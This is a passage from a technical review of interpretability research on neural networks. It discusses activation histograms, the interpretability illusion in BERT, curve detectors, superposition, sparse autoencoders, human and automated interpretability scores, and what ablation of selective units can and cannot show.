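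The size of the effect depends on replacing activations with zero, which changes strong activations more than weak ones. Replacing them with the unit's mean would give more weight to images with unusually low activations. A small change can also alter the network's output on an image it was already close to misclassifying, so an effect on an image doesn't prove that the image contains something the unit represents. But these details don't change the main conclusion that a label that fits 15 or 100 images leaves most of what a unit does unexplained.

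### The interpretability illusion

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can also share a theme that disappears when the dataset changes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in a language model whose final layer represents a sentence with 768 numbers. They treated each number as one neuron's activation and looked for the sentences that made it highest.

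In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Any one of these datasets would have supported a confident label for the neuron, but the three labels would have had nothing in common.

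Bolukbasi and colleagues then had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set contained the sentences with the strongest activations or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual neurons and in 14% of the random sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which combine all 768 numbers with random weights. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

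Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of activation space, so the sentences farthest along any direction differ from one dataset to the next. Second, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the farthest sentences along any direction tend to resemble each other. Third, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

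One study of a language model looked at weak activations as well as strong ones. For each neuron, it sorted a dataset's sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often each of 915 common words and punctuation marks appeared in each group. If a neuron tracks a word, the count should rise or fall steadily from the first group to the last. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word, compared with 1.7% when the groups were in random order. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady rise or fall in all four datasets.

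That share is small, but we would expect about 0.5% if the trends in the four datasets were unrelated. Some neurons therefore do track certain words in all four datasets. The words tracked by the most neurons were very common ones, such as "can" and "is", along with the quotation mark, unlike the vivid themes among the strongest sentences.

Vision networks may be less prone to the illusion. In BERT, random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. In an image classifier, however, Bau and colleagues found that random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves. The choice of image dataset can still mislead. A unit that responds to orange and black stripes might look like a butterfly detector on wildlife photographs and a road-barrier detector on street scenes.

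Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Merging the datasets is a weaker safeguard, since the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly might still all come from one of them. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies language models, used a merged collection and found that each set of strongest examples came from at least two of its datasets.

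### Drawing images from the whole range

To see a unit's weaker responses along with its strong ones, one can divide the range between its lowest and highest values into bins of equal width and draw the same number of images at random from each. Images drawn at random from the whole dataset would mostly produce weak responses. If activations are exponentially distributed, a random sample of 100 images will usually contain none with an activation above six times the mean.

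Bins with equal numbers of images, like the five groups used for BERT, have a similar drawback, because the top group mixes a few extreme responses with many moderate ones. They work especially badly for units like AlexNet's monarch unit, which is zero on 83% of images, so four of its five groups would contain only zeros.

Equal sampling from bins of equal width makes rare responses visible, but it also makes them look common. To recover the share of the dataset that shows a concept, one has to weight each bin by its size:

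share with concept = Σ (share of images in bin × share of bin with concept)

The table gives an invented example.

| Activation | Share of images | Mean activation | Share of bin with concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 90% | 0 | 1% |
| Weak | 9% | 1 | 10% |
| Medium | 0.9% | 5 | 60% |
| Strong | 0.1% | 20 | 95% |

Overall, 2.4% of the images show the concept. Nearly every strong response comes from one of these images, but only 4% of them produce a strong response, and 37% produce no response at all. The 37% is the least certain figure. If the person labelling the images wrongly reported the concept in one of every 100 images that produced no response, those errors would account for the entire 37%, and the share of images with the concept that produce a response above zero would be 100% instead of 63%.

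### A curve detector across its range

The best-documented example is the curve detector discussed earlier, unit 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1, which fires in 11% of cases and has an exponential upper tail. The researchers who studied it in 2020 drew images at random from different parts of this distribution and found a gradual change:

- The strongest activations came from curves close to the unit's preferred orientation.
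- Weak activations came from imperfect curves, which were too flat, slightly rotated or defective in some other way.
- Pre-activations near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, though some showed curves about 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.
- The most negative pre-activations came from curves rotated by more than 45 degrees.

Negative pre-activations are therefore as orderly as positive ones. A histogram of activations doesn't show this, because the ReLU maps both a straight line and a wrongly oriented curve to zero. Later layers also can't use this unit's output to distinguish the two. Parts of a patch that contribute negatively still affect the output, because they can keep it at zero when other parts of the same patch would have made it positive.

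One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves, without seeing their activations. The images came in equal numbers from bins 100 activation units wide. The four groups fell into clearly different parts of the activation range.

The unit fired on some images that the labeller had not marked as curves. The researchers traced which units in the previous layer had contributed and found that many of these images contained subtle curves. After hundreds of images, the labeller had also begun to see afterimages of curves and found faint curves hard to judge. These are good reasons to distrust some labels. But checking only the images on which the labels and the unit disagree can only raise the apparent agreement, so a fair check would also cover a sample of the images on which they agree.

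When the bins are weighted by how often each activation occurs, most of the images labelled as curves fall where the unit fires weakly or not at all. Curves dominate the strong responses, but strong responses are too rare to include most of the labelled curves. The researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. They gave no hit rates because, with curves so rare, labelling errors among the weak and silent cases could dominate the result, as in the invented example.

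### Weighting by expected value

As an alternative, the researchers weighted each activation by its contribution to the unit's expected value, which is its average output over the dataset:

contribution of activation a = a × p(a)

where p(a) is the probability density at a. An activation of 200 then counts twice as much as an activation of 100 that occurs equally often, and an activation of zero doesn't count at all. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the unit's output.

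In the invented example, images with the concept make up 15% of those on which the unit fires but contribute 35% of the expected value. The weighting gives strong responses more influence, but weaker ones still contribute. For an exponential tail, half the expected value comes from the strongest 19% of firing cases, which for unit 379 would be about 2% of all cases.

The measure assumes that an activation matters in proportion to its size. This is a reasonable first estimate, because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight. But subsequent ReLUs and max pooling can give a strong activation a disproportionately large effect, or a weak one no effect. The measure also gives no importance to an activation of zero, although the absence of a curve may help the network recognise something else.

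The 55% is a modest majority, and it includes imperfect curves. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. If they are right, the true share is higher, but the labels alone don't establish that.

They therefore based their case on more than the dataset. To call these units curve detectors, they made four separate claims:

- **Causality:** the curve itself makes the unit fire, and not something that tends to accompany curves. Many of the strongest images show clocks, for example, but images generated to maximise the activation contain curves, even when the procedure rewards variety.
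- **Generality:** the unit responds to many kinds of curve. Drawings of curves activated it over a wide range of sizes and largely regardless of colour and brightness.
- **Purity:** the unit has no second, unrelated function of any importance.
- **Family:** the ten curve units in the layer together cover all orientations.

Weak responses are the main evidence on purity, since a second function might appear only at low activations. The sampled images suggest that any such function is rare. The evidence for generality is strong, since simple drawings of curves raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The exception is that barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The ten units also leave some gaps between orientations, and units that respond to two orientations help fill them.

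### Cortical neurons with two features

A neuron in visual cortex that fires steadily without a stimulus can respond to one by firing less, though its firing rate can't be negative. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* examines such neurons in monkeys. Nikos Karantzas and his colleagues recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while the animals looked at photographs. They then trained artificial networks, which they call digital twins, to predict each neuron's response to an image.

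They kept the neurons whose predicted responses to new images correlated above 0.4 with the recorded averages. This left 443 neurons in V1 (98%) and 205 in V4 (52%). The models let them estimate each neuron's response to 1.2 million images, far more than anyone could show an animal.

The skewness of the predicted responses varied continuously from neuron to neuron, with a similar spread in V1 and V4. The researchers called a neuron non-sparse if its skewness was below 2, the value for an exponential distribution. This included 315 neurons in V1 (71%) and 168 in V4 (82%). They chose the cut-off for convenience, and a distribution can fall below it without being bell-shaped. A Gaussian with its lower half replaced by zeros has a skewness of 1.6, so a neuron silent on half the images could also count as non-sparse.

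Neurons that fired more while the screen was grey tended to have less skewed responses. In non-sparse neurons, some photographs raised firing above this baseline and others lowered it. In 293 of the 315 non-sparse V1 neurons, the ten images that drew the strongest responses resembled one another significantly more than random images did, and in 281 the ten that drew the weakest responses did too. In V4, both were true of all 168 neurons.

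A simple linear filter also has a most positive and a most negative response, and reversing light and dark in the image that produces one gives the image that produces the other. To test whether this could explain the results, the researchers simulated a V1 simple cell. The images that produced its weakest responses had the same orientation as those that produced its strongest, but a shifted pattern of light and dark. For real neurons, the two sets of images also differed in other ways, including orientation, spatial frequency and texture. The researchers saw no consistent rule linking a neuron's preferred feature to its suppressive one.

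They also tested whether both features shape responses to ordinary images. For each V4 neuron they measured how similar about 200,000 computer-generated images were to its strongest and weakest images, using a model trained on human judgements of similarity. They then fitted

response = c + α × (similarity to strongest) + β × (similarity to weakest)

where c, α and β are constants for that neuron. The formula explained an average of 23% of the variance in the predicted responses of non-sparse neurons and 13% in those of sparse neurons. When random images took the place of both extremes, the figures fell to 4% and 2%. Replacing only the weakest images made the fit worse for non-sparse neurons but hardly changed it for sparse ones, whose weak responses had little structure.

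This is good evidence that the suppressive feature matters, but two features explain less than a quarter of the variance even in the non-sparse neurons. Most of the evidence also comes from predicted responses. The skewness of predicted responses correlated with the skewness of recorded responses at only 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4, though the recorded values were themselves noisy because they came from as few as 75 images. The analysis excluded nearly half the V4 neurons because the models predicted their responses poorly, so the 82% figure may not hold for V4 as a whole.

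Two checks make it less likely that the suppression is an artefact of the models. For non-sparse neurons, the test image with the lowest predicted response generally produced a recorded response below baseline. Predictions from separately trained models also agreed on which images were extreme. However, the researchers did not run the most direct test, which would be to search for the most suppressive images and show them to the animals. The recordings also do not show whether firing falls because other neurons inhibit the cell or because it receives less excitation.

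### A bell-shaped response can be selective

If one feature excites a unit and another suppresses it, the unit's histogram can be almost a bell curve. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 on 90% of images. Feature A appears on another 5% and raises the mean by 2, while feature B appears on the remaining 5% and lowers it by 2. The combined histogram has a single hump and is symmetric, so its skewness is zero, and its excess kurtosis is only 0.57.

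A random image with A activates the unit more than a random image without A 93% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.93. A random image with B activates it less than a random image without B, also 93% of the time. Someone looking at the histogram would see a broadly tuned unit and might think it was unselective.

A ReLU with its threshold at the centre of this distribution would hide much of the selectivity for B. About 98% of the images with B would produce zero, but so would nearly half of the images without B, and the AUC for B would fall from 0.93 to about 0.75. A search for suppressive features in a ReLU network therefore has to use pre-activations.

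### Descriptions that cover the whole range

Automatic methods for labelling units long focused on the images that activate them most strongly. *CLIP-Dissect* picks each unit's label from a list of words. It uses CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, to score how well each word fits each image, then chooses the word whose scores best match the unit's activations. In practice, the word only has to describe images drawn from the 100 that activate the unit most strongly.

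Its creators also tried a simpler comparison across all images, which adequately described only one of eight units. They suspect that it gave too much weight to images that hardly activated the unit. But they judged the labels for these units alongside the five images that activated each unit most strongly, so a description that fitted the whole range of activations could look worse than one that fitted only the strongest. Their wider sampling, described earlier, still led them to conclude that researchers need to examine more than the few images with the strongest activations.

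Two years later the same researchers, Oikarinen and Weng, replaced the single label with a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁P(c₁) + w₂P(c₂) + ...

Here P(c) is the estimated probability that an image contains concept c, taken either from human labels or from SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP. The weights w come from fitting the unit's activations on all the training images. A search then reduces the list of concepts to at most ten per unit.

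One way to test a description of a unit is to use it to predict the unit's activations on new images, then correlate the predictions with the real activations. For the last group of layers in ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.12 for labels from Network Dissection, 0.19 for *CLIP-Dissect* and 0.38 for weighted sums based on SigLIP. The comparison favours the weighted sums because they combine several concepts with fitted weights, while the older methods give one label meant for the strongest responses. The predictions also came from a SigLIP model, though a different one, which could favour the SigLIP-based descriptions, but the weighted sums kept their advantage when a model from another family made the predictions.

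With a correlation of 0.38, the predictions explain only about 14% of the variance in the activations. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed on each image. A score of 1 means the loss didn't change, and a score of 0 is what they would get by always using the unit's mean activation. The weighted sums averaged 0.07, compared with 0.02 for *CLIP-Dissect*. Oikarinen and Weng think that better concepts and better models would help, but that much of the difficulty comes from the units themselves, which often have no simple description.

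The method is still useful for finding responses that don't show up in the strongest images. For each unit, Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range from zero to the maximum into eight equal bins and plotted which classes appeared in each. Unit 140 responded to different kinds of bird at different levels. Unit 136 responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs, so a label based on its top images would leave out dogs.

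The two concepts unit 136 responds to may be more closely related than they look, since ImageNet also has a class for dog sleds, so the unit may not be polysemantic. One could check this by testing the unit on dogs photographed indoors. The higher bins also contain far fewer images than the lower ones, so their proportions are less reliable.

An earlier method, clustered compositional explanations, divides each unit's activations into five ranges and describes each range with a logical formula. Oikarinen and Weng object that the resulting description can involve 15 concepts per unit, which is hard for a person to follow.

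### Separate bands for separate concepts

If different concepts occupy different parts of a unit's range, an intervention might target one concept without disturbing the others. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tried this in language models in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers a layer outputs, which can be positive or negative. They recorded these numbers for texts in known categories, such as business, sport or technology news, and drew a histogram for each category.

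Most of these histograms looked roughly Gaussian, and in the neurons most strongly activated by a category, the means for different categories were often well separated. For the Llama model, average skewness was close to zero on all five datasets, and average kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0 (a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3). Between 91% and nearly 100% of neurons passed a formal test of shape.

These figures are weaker evidence for a Gaussian shape than they seem. The average skewness can be zero even if some neurons have long left tails and others have long right tails. The test also allowed the cumulative distribution to differ from a Gaussian one by up to 0.1 at any point. A flat distribution and a double exponential each differ by only about 0.06, so both would pass.

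The bands don't need to be Gaussian for the idea to work, but they do need to be separate. For each concept, Haider and colleagues took the range

mean ± 2.5 × standard deviation

and set a neuron's value to zero only when it fell inside that range. They compared this with setting the whole neuron to zero. In GPT-2, they applied both methods to half the neurons in the second-to-last layer, using encyclopedia articles in 14 categories. Silencing the whole neurons lowered accuracy on the target category by 81 percentage points and on the other categories by 15. Silencing only the range lowered it by 78 and 1.5 points. This suggests that concepts do occupy partly different ranges, since the narrower intervention removed the target almost as completely while doing much less damage elsewhere.

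The separation was much poorer in Llama. Silencing the range in 30% of the neurons lowered accuracy by 99 points on the target category and by 66 points on the others, compared with 91 points on the others when whole neurons were silenced. Overlap between the bands would explain much of the 66-point loss. If two Gaussian bands have equal spread and means 2 standard deviations apart, the range for one concept also contains 69% of the values for the other. The means would have to be about 5 standard deviations apart for that share to fall below 1%.

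These results come from language models, and units after a ReLU in a vision network can't have symmetric bands around zero. But the results show another way that a selective neuron can have a histogram with a single hump. Suppose four equally common categories have Gaussian bands of activation with standard deviation 1 and means 1 apart. The combined histogram has one broad hump and an excess kurtosis of −0.42, but 98% of the time a random input from the highest band activates the neuron more than a random input from the lowest.

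## Whether the shape predicts interpretability or importance

A sparse histogram or high selectivity doesn't reliably show that people can understand a unit or that the network depends on it. In the largest test with human participants, units that fired rarely were about as easy to understand as units that fired often. Other researchers switched units off and found that losing selective units mainly affects a few classes, so accuracy averaged over all classes hardly changes.

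### How a sparse unit can serve several concepts

A unit that rarely fires may have more than one trigger, because a network can use the same unit for several rare concepts. Researchers call this sharing superposition. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, give the usual explanation that natural images probably contain more interpretable features than a layer has units. The network can then represent each feature by a pattern across several units, with the patterns for different features sharing units.

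Suppose a layer has four on-off units and the network has to represent six concepts, each present in 1% of images independently of the others. Four units form six different pairs, so each concept can have a pair of its own, and both units of the pair switch on when the concept is present. A unit in the next layer can detect the concept that belongs to units 1 and 2 by computing

ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1)

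where u₁ and u₂ are the two activations. The result is 1 when both units are on and 0 when only one is.

Each of the four units belongs to three pairs, so it fires on 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of images. Its activations have an excess kurtosis of about 29, which makes it look specialised. Yet each of its three concepts appears in only about a third of the images that activate it.

The code fails when two concepts appear in the same image. Their pairs together switch on at least three units, so the next layer detects at least one concept that is absent. If each concept is present in 1% of images, two or more appear together in 0.15% of images. If each is present in 30%, this rises to 58%. Sharing units therefore works best when concepts are rare, which also makes the shared units sparse.

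Klindt and colleagues looked for superposition in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used a clustering algorithm, K-means, to find combinations of units, then used a computer model of visual similarity to score how alike the five most activating images for each combination were. The combinations scored higher than the layer's 256 individual units, as superposition predicts. But K-means groups images with similar activations, so the images closest to the centre of a group should look somewhat alike even without superposition.

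Klindt and colleagues also report that more interpretable units are active on a smaller region of the space of natural images, but this is weak evidence that sparse units are easier to understand. They measured sparseness by the average distance between a unit's most activating images, and interpretability by the average similarity of such images. These two measures would be related for almost any set of units, and neither depends on how often a unit fires.

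### Tests with people

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how well people could predict a unit's responses. They tested 767 units from nine image classifiers, choosing layers at random and then units within them. Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two further images activated it more. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%. About 30 people judged each unit. Of the more than 130,000 responses collected, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

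With photographs as examples, the average score was around 80% for every classifier. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. ConvNeXt, with 89 million parameters, scored lower than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which has 6.8 million and is several years older. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't raise the score either.

The scores varied much more between units than between models, so Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether sparseness could explain the differences. They expected that a unit that seldom fires would be sensitive to one particular feature, which people might spot more easily. They measured sparseness in two ways:

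- the share of positions at which the unit's value was zero or negative, averaged over ImageNet's validation images
- the share of those images on which the value was zero or negative at every position

Neither measure had a strong relation to the human scores.

This is good evidence against a strong relation but doesn't rule out a weak one. With about 84 units per model, a measured correlation can easily differ from the true one by 0.2. The scores are also noisy, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If people can predict a unit's responses 80% of the time, a score based on 30 answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Still, a relation strong enough to let someone choose understandable units by their histograms would probably have been visible.

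The task may also favour units that are not sparse. A participant can succeed by recognising what the strongly activating images have in common, or by recognising what the weakly activating ones have in common and rejecting the image that matches them. Both methods can work for a broadly tuned unit that one feature excites and another suppresses, but only the first may work for a sparse unit, because the images that do not activate it can show almost anything.

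The high scores apply only to extreme activations. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme images, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations. Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and units that people had understood well at the extremes were not necessarily easy to understand with these images.

Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units to argue that the harder test was fair. Each histogram had a single hump that tapered off smoothly, so they expected moderate and extreme activations to reflect similar behaviour. The histograms are weak evidence for this because responses to different concepts can merge into one hump, as they did in the language-model neurons described earlier.

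### Automated scores for millions of units

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program in a follow-up paper, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The program compares the two test images with the examples using DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity fitted to human judgements. Its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. Random variation in the human answers would limit even an excellent measure to about 0.82.

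They also tested the program's predictions on new units. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest automated scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 people to judge them. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen units, and worst on the low-scoring units.

The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The average score per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54.

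Wider layers had higher scores, as expected under superposition, since concepts have to share units less in a layer with more units. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between width and score is 0.94 when layers of similar width are averaged into five groups, but only 0.26 across individual layers, so width explains little of the difference between one layer and another. Wider layers may also differ in other ways, such as depth.

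Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also followed a ResNet-50 through training. The average score rose steeply to about 0.93 during the first pass through the images, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, which people understand easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, some of the easiest units to understand respond to very common properties. A unit for blue could fire on a large share of images and still be easier to understand than a rarely active unit for an obscure combination of textures.

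### Universal neurons in language models

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for neurons that respond to the same text in models trained from different random starting weights. In three models, the pre-activations of these "universal" neurons had much higher skewness and kurtosis (heavier tails) than those of other neurons in the same layer. The universal neurons also had large negative biases and lower firing frequencies.

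The paper points out that one would expect this pattern from neurons that activate only for one specific feature. This interpretation is reasonable, but the statistics don't test it. Two models trained on similar text could learn the same polysemantic neuron, for example because the same two rare features are convenient to combine.

A heavy tail can also make a neuron look universal. Suppose two neurons in different models both output 13 on the same 1% of words, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 on all the others. Their activations have a correlation of 0.63, although they are unrelated on 99% of words. A study that identifies universal neurons by such correlations will tend to select neurons with rare, extreme activations. The shared extremes are still a real similarity between the models, but this selection makes the high kurtosis of universal neurons less surprising.

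The universal neurons also tended to have large weights. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights unless they help reduce the loss, so the paper takes large weights as a sign that the neurons are important. This links the shape of the distribution to importance only indirectly, and units in vision networks may behave differently.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition spreads concepts over many units, it may be possible to recover them as separate units. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with a second, usually wider network that learns to reproduce the activations of one layer. In a simple version, x is the list of the layer's activations, and the autoencoder computes

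f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

The list f contains the activations of the autoencoder's own units, which researchers often call latents or features. The matrices W and V hold weights, and b and c hold biases. Training adjusts all four to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activation. With a larger λ, fewer latents are active on any given input, and the reconstruction is usually less accurate.

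Training penalised frequent firing, so a latent's sparse histogram is no evidence that the latent has a clear meaning. That evidence has to come from other sources, such as images from the latent's whole activation range or tests with people.

In 2024 Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, where the curve units leave gaps between orientations. Some of the latents were curve detectors for the missing orientations. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units into latents with clearer meanings. The detectors for missing orientations are better evidence of interpretability than sparseness is, because the training objective didn't include curves and the known units had already suggested where more curve detectors might be.

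Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel varied the sparsity penalty for autoencoders trained on one layer of a ResNet-50. The original layer has 128 channels and an automated interpretability score of 0.854. An autoencoder ten times as wide has 1,280 latents, so the average firing frequency in the last column below is the average number of active latents divided by 1,280.

| Active latents per input | Interpretability score | Average firing frequency |
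|---|---|---|
| 233 | 0.892 | 18% |
| 138 | 0.908 | 11% |
| 99 | 0.916 | 8% |
| 75 | 0.915 | 6% |
| 60 | 0.919 | 5% |
| 49 | 0.918 | 4% |
| 41 | 0.922 | 3% |
| 35 | 0.918 | 3% |

The score rose as the firing frequency fell from 18% to about 8%, then barely changed at lower frequencies. Even the least sparse autoencoder scored higher than the original layer, but it also had many more units, so sparseness may not be the only reason. In a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912, the autoencoders made the representation sparser without clearly improving the score.

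*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that training a vision network with a sparsity loss, which penalises activation, improved several computed measures of interpretability overall. Because the training was changed, this is better evidence than a correlation that encouraging sparseness can make a network easier to understand. It doesn't show that the units that fire least within one network are the easiest to understand.

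*From What to How* (2025) found that, among the latents of an autoencoder for CLIP, those that fired more often on ImageNet tended to have higher "clarity", a computed estimate of how coherent a latent's example images would look to people. The paper notes that this contradicts the common assumption that sparseness promotes interpretability. The average of a latent's five strongest activations predicted clarity better than its firing frequency did.

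Part of this result may come from latents that rarely fire. If a latent is active on only 5 of 50,000 images and the clarity score uses 20 example images, at least 15 of the examples don't activate it, so the score will be low even if the 5 active images have an obvious theme. A fairer comparison would include only latents that fire on enough images to supply all the examples. Still, the result is a good reason not to discard a latent just because it fires often.

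Tests with people also show that latents trained to be sparse can differ in how easy they are to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract latents from six vision transformers. Participants predicted where a latent would fire on a new image, or described what it represented. The analysis included 13,400 responses from 377 people. Latents from four models trained for general use (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were consistently harder to understand than latents from supervised classifiers of similar size. The rankings from the two tasks agreed closely, so the result is less likely to depend on how people were tested.

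### Removing selective units

A selective unit could be important to a network even if people find it hard to describe. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether more selective units are more important. They forced each unit's activation to a fixed value, measured how much worse the network performed, and compared that drop with the unit's class selectivity, measured by CCMAS. They did this in three networks: a small one for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

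In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had little effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no clear relation. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

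These figures measure damage averaged over all classes, which can hide the effect of a selective unit. Suppose removing a unit lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and has no effect on the rest. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.03 points. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy on every class by 0.1 points would appear more than three times as important, although no class depends on it much.

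Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun, David Bau and Antonio Torralba therefore looked at individual classes in a 2018 study of networks trained on large image datasets. Removing any one unit hardly changed overall accuracy but could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. As in the earlier study, class selectivity predicted overall damage poorly, but it predicted damage to individual classes well, so average accuracy is a misleading measure of what selective units do. The ski-resort experiment described earlier also showed that one class can depend heavily on a small group of units.

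### What ablation can miss

The result of an ablation depends partly on the value that replaces the activation. Let a unit have mean activation m and standard deviation s. Setting it to zero changes its activation by an average squared amount of m² + s², while setting it to its mean changes it by s². The ratio is

s² / (m² + s²) = 1 − a

where a is the Treves-Rolls measure. For a unit that fires equally strongly on 2% of images and is otherwise silent, the ratio is 0.98, so the two methods make changes of nearly the same size. For a broadly tuned unit with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is only 0.04.

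Setting the broadly tuned unit to zero mostly removes a constant. The next layer's weights and biases were trained with an input of about 5 on every image, so its units may malfunction without it. A bias could have supplied the same constant, so the damage doesn't prove that the unit's variation from image to image is important. Ablation to zero can make dense units look more important than sparse ones for a reason unrelated to what they detect.

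Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero, and used zero in their experiments. This is surprising, since setting a unit to its mean changes its activation less on average. One possible explanation is that many of the units were usually silent. Setting such a unit to its mean adds a weak false signal to nearly every image, and these signals could accumulate when many units are fixed at once.

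Removing a single unit may also have little effect because another unit is redundant with it. If two units detect snow and either is enough for the network to recognise snow scenes, removing one will do no damage, but removing both could make those scenes unrecognisable. A low score in a single-unit ablation therefore shows that the network can work without that unit, but the concept it detects may still be important.

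Morcos and colleagues discuss a related problem with dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of units at each step. A network can withstand dropout by storing the same information in several units. In their MNIST networks, removing units did little harm as long as the share removed was below the dropout rate. Above that rate, performance fell much faster in networks that had memorised random labels than in those trained on correct ones.

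Heavy dependence on single units can also be a sign of poor learning. The same researchers trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10. The five that classified new images best were less affected by the removal of units than the five that classified them worst. A network may therefore depend on a unit because it has memorised its training images or has no other unit that can do the same job, rather than because the unit represents a well-learned concept.

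Ablation also can't show how the network would have developed without selective units, because the other units have already adapted to them. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos addressed this by adding a term to the training loss that either rewarded or penalised class selectivity. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Training for higher selectivity lowered accuracy in every model they tested.

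Good classification therefore does not require high class selectivity in single units, at least in these networks, because combinations of units can separate the classes. The experiments are less informative about selectivity for other concepts. A unit that detects wheels perfectly may respond about equally to cars, buses and bicycles, so it has low selectivity for any one class, and a penalty on class selectivity could leave it largely unchanged.

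### Whether the strength of firing matters

The long tail of a sparse histogram shows differences in how strongly a unit fires, but a classifier may not need those differences. In 2014 Pulkit Agrawal, Ross Girshick and Jitendra Malik made the activations of a convolutional network binary by replacing every positive value with 1. Classifiers trained on these binary features were almost as accurate as those trained on the original ones, so most of the information needed to recognise the classes was in which units fired.

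Agrawal and colleagues found that new classifiers trained only on whether each neuron was active, and not how strongly, did nearly as well as those trained on the full activations. This seems to conflict with the finding that removing a network's highest activations makes its accuracy collapse. However, the new classifiers could adjust to the missing strengths during training. The later layers of an existing network can't, because their weights were learned with the original strengths. A network can therefore depend on the long tails of its activation distributions even when a new classifier could do nearly as well without them.
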